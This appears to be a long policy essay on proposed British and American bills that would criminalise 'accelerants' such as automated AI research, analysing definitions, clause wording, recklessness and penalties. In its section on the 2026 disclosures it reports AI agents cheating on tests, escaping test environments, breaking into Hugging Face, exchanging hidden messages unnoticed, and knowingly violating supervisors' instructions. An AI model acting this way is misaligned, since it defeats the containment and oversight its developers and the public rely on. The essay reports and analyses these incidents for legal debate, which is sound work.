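# Prohibited "accelerants" in AI legislation: defining research that speeds up dangerous AI without deterring ordinary science

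## What an accelerant is and why lawmakers want to ban research

In British draft legislation of 2026, an accelerant is a scientific or technological goal that ministers have named in regulations and that would make superintelligent AI significantly more likely or more feasible. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make pursuing such a goal a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Superintelligence means, roughly, AI that can outdo humans and escape their control. Lawmakers in Washington have proposed related bans in different words. All these proposals raise the old question of whether a state should forbid a line of research before it has harmed anyone, and the more practical question of whether anyone can define that research well enough for a statute.

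A project from April 2026 shows the difficulty. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave a group of Claude agents (AI programs that plan and carry out long tasks) an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. Their score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic puts into production. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring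 rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

This work can accurately be described as ordinary science, since a supervisor set a question and assistants ran experiments to answer it, as in most laboratories. People worried about superintelligence also want that question answered. But it is also accurate to say that AI agents were improving the way another AI model learns, and that the human share of the work had shrunk to setting the question and deciding how to score the answer. Anyone who thinks superintelligence will come from AI doing AI research will see a company that is already some way toward it.

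### Accelerants, precursors and restricted research

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, coined the legal use of "accelerant" when it drafted the British bill, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. In the draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a "precursor" is anything the bill restricts on the way to superintelligence. Precursors can be resources (above all computing power), skills (such as breaking into computer systems without human direction) or accelerants, which are research goals. Ministers would have to name automated AI research and development as an accelerant from the start, and could add others later.

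The draft covers the use of AI in a laboratory only when the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning that it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. The April project seems to meet the first condition easily. Whether it meets the second depends on how large a "stage" is, because people fixed the problem in advance but apparently did not approve the experiments one by one.

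The American counterpart, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, refers to "precursor characteristics" instead of accelerants. These are traits of an AI system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first on the bill's list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article opposing the bill. The American bill therefore bans AI systems with certain traits, whereas the British one bans work with a certain aim. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, uses a third term, "restricted research".

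The bills also define superintelligence differently. In ControlAI's draft, a superintelligent system is one that can seriously damage British security because it can defeat or sidestep the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, sets a lower bar. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI that did most office work as well as people do, but posed no security threat, could therefore count as superintelligent under the American bill and not under the British one. Because a precursor is whatever leads to superintelligence, the two bills also restrict different research.

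### How AI research could come to run itself

Researchers improve AI models in a cycle. They pick a problem, such as a model making too many mistakes in long calculations, and think of a change to the training method that might help. They write the code, train a small test model, measure the result and decide what to try next. Changes that work go into the next large model. In automated AI research, AI systems do a substantial part of this work. How much they do varies, from writing code on request, to running a whole experiment that a person has specified, to devising the experiments as well, as the agents of April 2026 did.

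Recursive self-improvement begins when a model helps to build its successor, and the successor, being a better researcher, builds the next model faster or better than its predecessor could have. Anthropic uses the term only for the far end of this process, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It says that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. According to the company, Claude now matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if that weakness persists, because people who spend their time only on choosing directions can steer far more work than before.

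Some researchers think these claims are overblown. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on AI companies jumping on a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who expects AI simply to keep progressing, perhaps at a faster pace. They have a point, since Anthropic is describing its own products and has reasons to make them sound momentous. Still, a law restricting automated research would have an effect before the full loop closes, because the earlier stages already exist.

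Large computers are much easier to find than research, because chips come from a few factories and data centres use enough electricity to be noticed. Lawmakers still want to ban research because computing power is only one of the two things that make AI better. The other is software in a wide sense: training algorithms, data quality, and the tools and prompts around a model. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* attributes about half of AI progress over the preceding five years to software. That figure is a guess, but the argument holds even if it is well off.

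Suppose a model's ability depends on the amount of computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. If a government sets a compute threshold, a quantity of computation above which a rule applies, efficiency can keep rising even if nobody exceeds it. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a laboratory can stay under the threshold and train a model that would once have needed ten times the permitted computation. The government can lower the threshold, but each reduction extends the rule to smaller computers and more people. It also cannot recall a method that has been published. People who fear superintelligence therefore want to restrict the research itself, especially automated research, which could make efficiency rise much faster. The same speaker thought that AI able to do all AI research might speed up software progress tenfold.

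One objection to a separate ban on research is that limiting computers already limits research, because researchers need large computers to test their ideas. The speaker listed costly experiments as a possible bottleneck, along with diminishing returns and the time needed to train each new model from scratch, but judged none of them decisive. If experiments are the main bottleneck, much of the case for a separate ban goes away.

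### Dual use, contributing and chill

Three ideas from older arguments about science and law recur throughout this debate.

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for good or harm. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of a defensive project. A software maker can use such findings to fix its product, and a criminal can use them to break in. The problem is more acute in AI safety research. If the method from the April project did work at full scale, it would help people supervise powerful AI, but it would also help anyone who wanted to train a stronger model without paying for correct answers. This makes it difficult to write a research exemption, a clause that excludes some or all research from a law. An exemption for safety work would also allow much of the work that makes models more capable, while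 a ban with no exemption would stop some of the work that might make a ban unnecessary.

Enabling a dangerous step is also different from contributing to it. Work enables a step if the step would be impossible or much harder without it. Suppose a laboratory wants an AI system to run experiments unattended, but the system loses track of its work after an hour. An engineer who builds a memory that keeps it on course for a week has enabled the automation. A student who fixes a small bug in a free programming library that the laboratory happens to use has only contributed to it, because the fix helps very little and somebody else would soon have made it.

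A ban on research that contributes to dangerous AI would cover much of computer science and a fair amount of statistics and electrical engineering, since nearly any advance in those fields helps someone train AI. A ban on research that enables dangerous AI would be narrower, but a court would have to decide how hard the dangerous step would have been without the accused's work, and often nobody knows. ControlAI's draft uses both words in a clause about an annual government report, which would cover research that may "constitute, enable or contribute to" a prohibited accelerant.

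A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they are unwilling or unable to risk breaking a law. For example, a hospital research group might want an AI agent to improve the model that reads its scans, with the agent choosing some of the experiments. The hospital's lawyer thinks the project is probably legal. But if the lawyer is wrong, the penalty could be life in prison, so the group drops the project and no court ever considers whether it was legal.

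A law's chilling effect is worse when its boundary is vague, because careful people then avoid even legal work near it. It is also worse when the law punishes recklessness, which means taking an unreasonable risk of a forbidden result without intending it. According to Reason, the American bill's criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. A scientist accused of recklessness could not rely on good intentions as a defense. Chilling effects are also hard to count, because people seldom record why they abandoned a project.

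### What brought the bills forward in 2026

The immediate cause was a series of disclosures that summer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admitted that AI systems under test had looked for ways to cheat, escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the information they needed. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who took up ControlAI's bill, led with this incident in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, adds that Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged break-ins by their own systems. It also says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of hidden messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

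These incidents were failures of containment. None of the accounts describes an AI system improving another, and better-sealed test environments would address the failures more directly than a ban on a research goal. The sponsors connect the incidents to research by arguing that companies that cannot contain their current systems should not use them to build stronger ones. That inference is reasonable, but the incidents alone don't establish it.

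Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. Within days, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and the government had declined, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Later that month, Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

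Neither of the two main bills is likely to become law soon. Bills from individual British MPs very rarely pass (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*), and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the American bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

By November the argument had turned from escaped agents to research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's part in the research. Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) the next day. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next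 one. Anthropic had already adopted its own 14-day wait (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). So the head of a leading laboratory now accepts that the law may regulate automated research, at least by slowing it down.

### Five positions

People who have thought about such laws hold five main positions.

- Ban research goals. The state names the aims that nobody may pursue, beginning with automated AI research, and punishes those who pursue them. This is the British bill.
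- Ban systems that can automate research. The forbidden thing is an AI system with a certain capacity, whatever its makers were trying to do. This is the American bill.
- Restrict research through an expert body. Specialists keep a list of restricted work and revise it as the field changes, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.
- Regulate large systems and leave research free. Rules apply to models or computing clusters above a compute threshold, and scientists may study and publish what they like.
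- Ban no research. The law punishes harm when somebody causes it. Reason objects to the American bill in this spirit, for banning systems over what they could do.

They disagree on three points. The first is whether accelerants can be defined clearly enough that researchers know beforehand whether a project is banned and a court would later agree. The second is how much lawful science a ban would deter, which depends partly on the definition, since a broader one is harder to evade but scares off more researchers. The third is whether a ban would slow dangerous development at all. Someone can think the definition is clear and still oppose a ban because the work would move abroad. ControlAI's draft would not cover research carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom, so it also requires ministers to seek an international agreement.

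## The case for banning named research goals: the British bill

ControlAI and Alex Sobel want the law to apply before anyone has built a superintelligent system, because any system that meets the definition in ControlAI's draft can evade the police, who could hardly enforce the law against it. A ban therefore has to stop people while they are still working towards superintelligence, and Parliament has to decide what counts as working towards it.

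### The argument from ControlAI and Sobel

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay published by ControlAI in April 2026, Leahy and Alfour argue that the worst risks from AI come from superintelligence and policy should target it directly. They reject a halt to new American data centres, partly because companies would respond by shifting money and staff to improving algorithms. As evidence they cite Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, on the cost of training GPT-2, an early language model. The original may have cost around $43,000, and an equivalent now costs about $73. Some of that nearly 600-fold fall presumably comes from cheaper and faster chips, so the figure overstates what research achieved. But a fall a tenth as large would still be enough to undermine a limit on data centres.

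The essay also gives a reason to think a law about aims could work. Prosecutors usually find aims hard to prove, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have said publicly that they are building superintelligence. After a ban they would stop saying so, but it would then be harder for them to recruit researchers and raise money for a goal that nobody may mention.

Sobel puts more weight on national security and diplomacy. He argues that the threat of losing control grows the longer governments put off international talks, and that Britain can start them when it chairs the G20 next year. His case doesn't depend on the bill passing. He expects the bill to "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep", and according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), members of Parliament often introduce bills with little chance of becoming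 law to raise awareness of an issue. Sobel also belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. That is a looser commitment than supporting this bill, since someone can want binding rules without wanting to imprison researchers.

He and ControlAI had already worked together on a cyber-security bill amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upend international stability. The new bill does not require a threat to international stability, so its test for superintelligence is probably easier to meet. If so, more research goals can qualify as accelerants.

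### Resources, skills and accelerants

Leahy and Alfour use "precursors" to mean all the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing superintelligence. ControlAI's draft restricts resources, skills and accelerants in different ways.

A precursor resource is a measurable and essential input, and the Home Secretary must name computing power as one. The draft does not limit how much of it anyone may use, but suppliers that the Home Secretary designates must keep a register of their customers, recording how much computing each one gets and, as far as they know, what for. Every supplier, designated or not, must also report a customer it suspects of an offence under the bill. A cloud company that suspected a university group of automating AI research would therefore have to tell the Home Secretary.

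Precursor skills are abilities of AI systems, and ministers must name four of them: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can act with little or no real human direction. Ministers must also write precautions for developers, such as filtering training data so that a model learns less about hacking. A developer who ignores the precautions without a reasonable excuse faces a fine.

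Before issuing those precautions, ministers must describe the threat to Parliament, explain how each precaution reduces it, and give evidence that the precautions restrict no more activity than the threat requires. They must review this assessment at least every six months. The burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk.

None of these requirements applies to accelerants. The bill's harshest restriction is its outright ban on pursuing a named goal, which carries a possible life sentence. Yet ministers can add a goal without publishing any evidence that the ban is necessary or that a narrower one would fail. ControlAI could fairly reply that precautions make no sense for work that nobody may do, but that doesn't explain why ministers should have to justify a rule about filtering data and not a new crime. One short amendment could require ministers to publish this evidence for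 accelerants too, and the ban would stay in place.

### What clause 6 covers

Clause 6 defines an accelerant as a research goal that meets both of two conditions: people would reasonably expect achieving it to make superintelligence "significantly more likely or significantly more feasible", and ministers have named it, or a description that fits it, in regulations.

The words "likely" and "feasible" cover different situations. A method that cuts training costs by 90% makes superintelligence more feasible, whether or not anyone wants to build it. A result that persuades investors to fund an attempt might make it more likely without removing any technical obstacle. Because either is enough, a defendant gains little by arguing that nobody would use the result. The test also depends on what people would reasonably expect, so a researcher's sincere belief that superintelligence is impossible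 wouldn't help.

"Significantly" is harder to apply because the draft gives no number, time period or baseline. A court would have to compare the chance of superintelligence if the project succeeded with the chance if it failed, even though no superintelligent system exists and experts disagree widely about what would produce one. Courts apply words like "significant" elsewhere, usually with the help of experience. Judges can tell whether a driver added to the danger because they have seen many car accidents, but they have no comparable experience with superintelligence.

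Under ControlAI's design, no goal is an accelerant until ministers have named it, so researchers could check a list instead of guessing which goals a court might think dangerous. Ministers could also update the list faster than Parliament can pass a new Act. If they concluded, for example, that giving AI systems a long-lasting memory would bring superintelligence much closer, they could name that goal in regulations, which both Houses would vote on.

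However, the list does not settle whether research that fits a named description is illegal if it would hardly bring superintelligence closer. Suppose ministers have named automated AI research, and a hospital group lets an AI agent redesign the small model that reads its scans. The group's aim may fit the description, but better scan-reading would hardly bring superintelligence closer. Read grammatically, clause 6 requires each particular objective to meet both conditions, so the group has done nothing illegal. But the offence itself refers to activities "falling within the description" of an accelerant, which could mean that only the description counts. The first reading protects a lot of harmless work, but requires the court to predict whether an objective would bring superintelligence closer, which the list seemed to make unnecessary. The second gives researchers a clearer rule but criminalises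 far more of them.

The draft requires ministers to list automated AI research as the first accelerant but sets no deadline for doing so, although it gives them six months to set up protections for whistle-blowers. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the ban on pursuing accelerants would have no effect until ministers made the regulations listing them. A reluctant government could therefore delay the most important part of the law for some time.

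The draft defines automated AI research as the aim of enabling AI systems, acting with material autonomy, to carry out AI research and development "to a substantial extent". Six kinds of work follow as examples:

- devising, choosing or refining hypotheses, architectures, training methods, tests or experiments;
- designing, building, training, testing or improving AI systems or their parts;
- collecting or generating data and training signals that improve AI;
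- designing or changing the feedback, rewards or self-correction that AI systems learn from;
- running AI research or engineering projects from end to end;
- designing, making or testing chips and other equipment intended mainly for AI.

The examples are not exhaustive, and several describe what laboratories do every day. AI models already produce training data for other models, and engineers use software that learns to lay out chips. The list therefore does little to narrow the ban, whose scope depends instead on "substantial extent", which the draft does not define, and on material autonomy.

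It is also unclear who is "enabling" the AI. A company that builds a research agent and sells it to laboratories clearly aims to enable AI systems to do research, but a laboratory that buys and runs the agent is using an ability that somebody else created. Prosecutors could argue that the laboratory also enables the research by supplying computers, data and permission. They would probably need that argument, because otherwise a British laboratory could run as much automated research as it liked with an agent built in California.

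### Human approval as a defence and a loophole

An AI system lacks material autonomy if a person specified or approved the aims and methods before "each material stage of direction or design". A project therefore falls outside the ban if a person approves the AI system's ideas before each stage, however much the system shapes the project.

The rule is useful to a laboratory that wants to obey the law, which can have its agents stop at set points, require a researcher to approve the next step, and keep the records. The rule also reflects people's fear that nobody will be in charge of automated research.

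The difficulty is deciding what counts as a stage. For example, a researcher might approve a plan for forty experiments on Friday evening. After a surprising result on Saturday, the agents might abandon half the plan, then design and finish twenty new experiments before anyone returns. If the whole weekend is one stage, a person approved it in advance, but if the redesign begins a new stage, the agents have had material autonomy since Saturday. The draft gives no way to choose between these readings, and the choice could determine whether the researcher has committed a crime.

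A laboratory that wants to avoid the law could do so more easily, because Clause 6 requires a person's approval but sets no standard for it. The approver need not understand the proposal, spend a minimum time on it or have the power to reject it. A company could employ someone to click "approve" on several hundred proposals a day and keep almost all the speed of automation.

ControlAI evidently knew about this danger, because clause 5 of its draft addresses it. Under that clause, an AI system can still have a precursor skill "independently" when human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or falls short of meaningful direction or control. Clause 6 has no such wording, so a court comparing the two might conclude that the drafters meant to accept even perfunctory approval of research.

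Copying the clause 5 wording into clause 6 would close the loophole but make the law somewhat less certain. Researchers who now need only a record of approval would have to worry about whether a court would find that approval meaningful. A better fix might be to specify what approval involves, for instance that a named person with relevant expertise reads the proposal and can refuse it. This would also slow automated research, because people can read only so many proposals in a day, but the bill's supporters would see the delay as a benefit.

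### The crimes

Clause 14 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities "falling within the description of an ASI precursor accelerant" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This wording doesn't fit clause 6, which defines an accelerant as an objective, because an activity can pursue an objective but can't fall within the description of one.

Clause 14 can be read in two ways. It may ban activities that people carry out to achieve the named goal, in which case prosecutors would have to prove the defendant's purpose. Or it may ban the kinds of work listed in clause 6, whatever their purpose, in which case it might be enough that the defendant meant to do the work. An engineer who let an agent tune a speech-recognition model, with no thought of automating AI research in general, would probably be innocent on the first reading and might well be guilty on the second. The first reading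 fits the bill better, because ControlAI presents it as a ban on goals. Adding a few words, such as "for the purpose of achieving", would secure that reading.

On either reading, an incompetent attempt to automate AI research would be as illegal as a successful one, because people can pursue an objective without reaching it. This follows from the bill's logic, since ControlAI wants the law to apply before anybody succeeds.

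Clause 7 goes further by making it a crime to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Accelerant research automatically counts as facilitation, so prosecutors would not have to show that the defendant wanted superintelligence or had even thought about it. Intentional accelerant research would be a crime under both clause 7 and clause 14, so clause 14 seems to add very little.

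Clause 7 also covers recklessness, which clause 14 does not. Under clause 8, people are reckless if there was a substantial risk that their activities could develop superintelligence or facilitate it, and they either failed to give that risk due consideration or went ahead anyway, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. English criminal law usually requires that a reckless defendant was aware of the risk, but under clause 8 a person who never thought of it could be guilty. For example, a programmer might write a tool for scheduling experiments and never ask whether it would let AI agents run a laboratory unattended. Clause 14 would not apply, because the programmer did not intend to automate research, but clause 7 might.

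The court must presume a substantial risk if someone's activities have materially improved a precursor skill or are materially connected with such an improvement. The presumption could cover much ordinary AI development, because models that get better in general tend to get better at hacking too. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement by the British AI minister, reports government tests in which the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The court would presume a substantial risk from the work of any laboratory behind such a model, but the laboratory could still argue that it had considered the risk properly and acted reasonably.

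The draft rules out three defences to the intentional offence in clause 7: that the work was meant to produce benefits, that it followed a voluntary code of practice, and that it was an "adjunct to research for other purposes". Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one would therefore be no defence. Ruling out the adjunct defence sensibly stops a company from excusing its automated research by attaching it to a programme on cancer or AI safety. But it also affects researchers whose AI work really is secondary, such as a climate scientist who has an agent improve a weather model's training method to get better forecasts. The draft contains no research exemption that would let a court consider this purpose when deciding guilt. It also doesn't protect publication or purely theoretical work, and this omission leaves it open to challenge on grounds of free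 expression.

The government would not be exempt either, because both sets of bans bind the Crown. If the government's AI Security Institute wanted agents to devise and run experiments on making models safer, its staff would need to approve each stage, as anyone else would.

### Penalties and the people who helped

Clause 17 sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for individuals. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and further daily fines if it continues. The court must also order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of relevant models, data, code and research records. Clause 18 extends these penalties to accelerant research.

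The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and a judge would have to consider the offender's role, seniority, precautions and cooperation. A junior researcher would presumably get much less than a chief executive. Even so, the draft sets the same maximum for trying to automate part of a laboratory's work as for building a superintelligent system. ControlAI can argue that the danger is so great that the state must deter every step towards it.

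Clause 22 treats an individual as having committed somebody else's offence if they are "wholly or partly responsible" for it or take part in activities that "constitute or contribute to" it. The clause sets no minimum contribution and does not require the prosecution to prove that the individual knew about the offence. General criminal law already punishes people who assist a crime, but it usually requires the prosecution to prove more about what they knew and intended.

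The draft puts those questions into a defence, which the individual has to establish. Defendants must show all three of these things: that they did not intend to take part in activities that would or might amount to an offence or contribute to one, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A person who had no idea, and no reason to suspect, could still fail for having taken no steps. Because the defence includes the word "might", a cautious researcher whose lawyer says a project might possibly contribute to an offence can no longer claim ignorance if the project goes ahead. A researcher who never asks may find it easier to claim ignorance but harder to show reasonable steps.

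Clause 35, on the annual government report, also covers research that may "constitute, enable or contribute to" accelerants, but it creates no crime. Ministers can reasonably watch a wider range of research than they forbid, and the reports could help them decide which goals to name next. Clause 22, however, attaches a possible life sentence to "contribute to", the loosest of the three verbs. If ControlAI wants to reach the people who make automated research possible, "enable" would cover most of them and leave out the student who fixes a bug in a free programming library.

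The draft softens these rules by requiring ministers to set up a scheme under which people can report accidental results without fear of prosecution, provided that they took prescribed measures to avoid an offence. But it also lets ministers order work to stop, without going to court, if they reasonably believe that someone is likely to break the law and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. Most researchers might be more likely to face such an order than a jury trial. The draft sets no maximum length for these orders and no special route of appeal.

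### Errors in the cross-references

Several clauses contain incorrect cross-references. The most important error is in clause 6, where the duty to name automated AI research appears as a third item in the definition of an accelerant, although it is plainly a separate rule. If it were subsection (2), every later reference in the clause would be correct. As printed, the sentence requiring both Houses to approve new accelerants refers only to itself. On a literal reading, ministers could therefore add accelerants under the default procedure, in which regulations become law unless either House votes them down.

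Clause 18 sets the penalty for an offence under "section 14(1)", but clause 14 has no subsections. The provision on fines for ignoring precautions cites the wrong subsection of clause 13, and the clause on emergency plans cites clause 36 for a definition that is in clause 35. Whistle-blowers are to receive immunity from prosecution "under this Part", but that phrase appears in Part 4, on enforcement, while the crimes of developing superintelligence and pursuing accelerants are in Parts 2 and 3.

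Judges can correct obvious slips like these, and parliamentary lawyers would probably catch them before a bill passed, so the slips are little evidence of whether a law on accelerants could work. The mismatch between objectives and activities is more serious, because a court would have to choose between two different crimes.

### Can Britain ban a precursor alone?

ControlAI's own writing contains an argument against this part of its bill. Leahy and Alfour think that a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it. But they oppose unilateral bans on precursors, which have military, scientific and economic uses, because a country that gave them up alone would lose those benefits and have to hope that its rivals followed. "Unilaterally banning any of them would be a hit to America", they write. They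 recommend international agreements whose restrictions begin only after enough countries have joined.

The British bill mostly follows this advice. It monitors computing power without capping it, and it requires precautions over dangerous skills. The exception is the ban on accelerants, which would apply in Britain even if no other country had one. The essay lists techniques as precursors, and automated AI research has the same mix of uses that makes Leahy and Alfour unwilling to have one country give up data centres alone.

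ControlAI's introduction to the draft comes closest to an answer, presenting a domestic ban "as a first step toward an international agreement". On this view, Britain goes first so that it has something to offer when it asks other countries to follow. Leahy and Alfour had dismissed similar reasoning about data centres as a leap of faith.

A better reply for ControlAI is that the essay's discussion of unilateral bans concerns computing power and existing AI systems, and is addressed to the United States, which has much more of a lead to lose. ControlAI could also argue that automated AI research belongs with superintelligence itself. If the danger is a research process that escapes control, the country where it happens bears the risk first, just as with a finished system, and so has a selfish reason to forbid it. I find this reply the most promising, but it justifies banning only research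 that is close to escaping control, and clause 6 also covers earlier, more modest automation.

### Reception and progress

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbench MP argue briefly for a new law. According to Stan, the MPs and peers who then wrote to the prime minister to support it included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith.

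The government refused to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* on the day the bill was introduced. A day earlier, Narayan had told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's escapes by AI agents. If so, the escapes support better security but only weakly support banning research. Later that month, ministers restated in a written answer their general policy that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). ControlAI's supporters can fairly object that this policy hardly covers automated research. A company that uses AI to build its next model may not be supplying anything to anyone at the time, so a regulator of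 banks or hospitals would have no reason to get involved.

MPs probably never debated Sobel's bill, which was due for its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November. The Commons sat that day, but UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists other private members' bills first, starting with planning, cancer and coastal health. Bills low on the list usually progress only if nobody objects, according to the tracking website Parallel Parliament. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate six days later as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI systems. It is unclear whether anyone formally objected to Sobel's bill or he postponed it.

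Sobel's bill may also be worded differently from ControlAI's draft. At this stage, Parliament may have only a bill's title and a short summary. Sobel could still correct the cross-references or rewrite clause 6 before MPs have a text to vote on.

The government has since changed its position, though it has not backed a ban. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, which had concluded that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham proposed four principles for international talks: human control, openness about risks, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside AI laboratories. They could see whether researchers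 really read and approve what their agents propose. Otherwise, a court applying clause 6 would have to work this out from the company's own records.

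## The case for banning systems that can automate research: the American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, restricts AI systems according to what they can do. A system able to automate AI research would be illegal even if its makers had only wanted a better assistant for accountants, and even if a person approved every step it took. A court would therefore not have to determine whether a researcher really read what AI agents proposed.

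The argument for this approach is that the danger doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. Suppose a company trains a general model for office work, and the model can program and plan well enough to run an AI laboratory. The company may have no interest in automating research, but it could change its mind later, or a thief could copy the model and use it for that purpose. Prosecutors would struggle to show under the British draft that the company had pursued an accelerant. A case under the American bill would depend mainly on what the model can do, which experts could test by giving it research tasks.

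Sanders told reporters that if AI companies' leaders say they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, as well as damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. Casar objects to companies basing voluntary commitments on their own tolerance for risk, which he says no other industry gets to do.

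These are reasons to regulate advanced AI, but a strict licensing scheme might address them as well as a ban would. The break-in at Hugging Face is a better argument for focusing on what systems can do. Axios reported that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, so their makers' aims were a poor guide to what they would do. A ban on research goals would not have covered those agents, but the American bill lists the ability to hack.

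### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason, and lists six. Press accounts describe five of them:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development;
- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
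- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning to help people design weapons that they otherwise couldn't;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity to modify its own functions.

The sixth may be the ability to resist being switched off. Under Sanders and Casar's proposal, a new federal department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including this one and the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks.

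"Could lead to" is a weak standard for a criminal statute, because nobody can rule out that a longer memory or better planning could lead to superintelligence. The British draft at least requires a goal of making superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. If the six traits in the American bill are the whole definition, "could lead to" just explains why they are on the list. If they are only examples, prosecutors could bring a case over a trait that Congress never named. American drafters usually write "means" for a complete definition and "includes" for an open one, so this would be easy to settle.

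Even the listed traits are broad. Poker programs have bluffed professional players since 2017, and bluffing is a way of deceiving humans. No prosecutor would charge someone over a poker program, but researchers shouldn't have to rely on prosecutors' restraint. A court could exclude such programs by requiring that a system have a listed trait and that the trait could lead to superintelligence in that system. The court would then have to predict where superintelligence will come from, as it might under clause 6 of the British draft.

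The definition of superintelligence changed during September. The sponsors' first summary included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill they introduced three weeks later defines superintelligence as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An AI that only equalled people at office work would therefore no longer seem to count. In principle, the change also narrows which systems count as precursors, but "could lead to" is so loose that it probably makes little difference to them.

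### Developing, possessing, funding and deploying

No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the traits. Deployment includes internal use. A law that applied only to products on sale would miss this use, and a laboratory could have a model work on its successor for months before releasing either.

The ban on possession goes furthest. It would apply to a university that had downloaded a capable model to a server and never run it. The ban on funding could apply to investors and charitable foundations, though a court would have to decide whether giving money to a laboratory counts as funding a particular system.

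The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American courts usually call people reckless only if they knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. Under that test, a programmer who never thought about the risk would have a defence that might not be available under clause 8 of the British draft.

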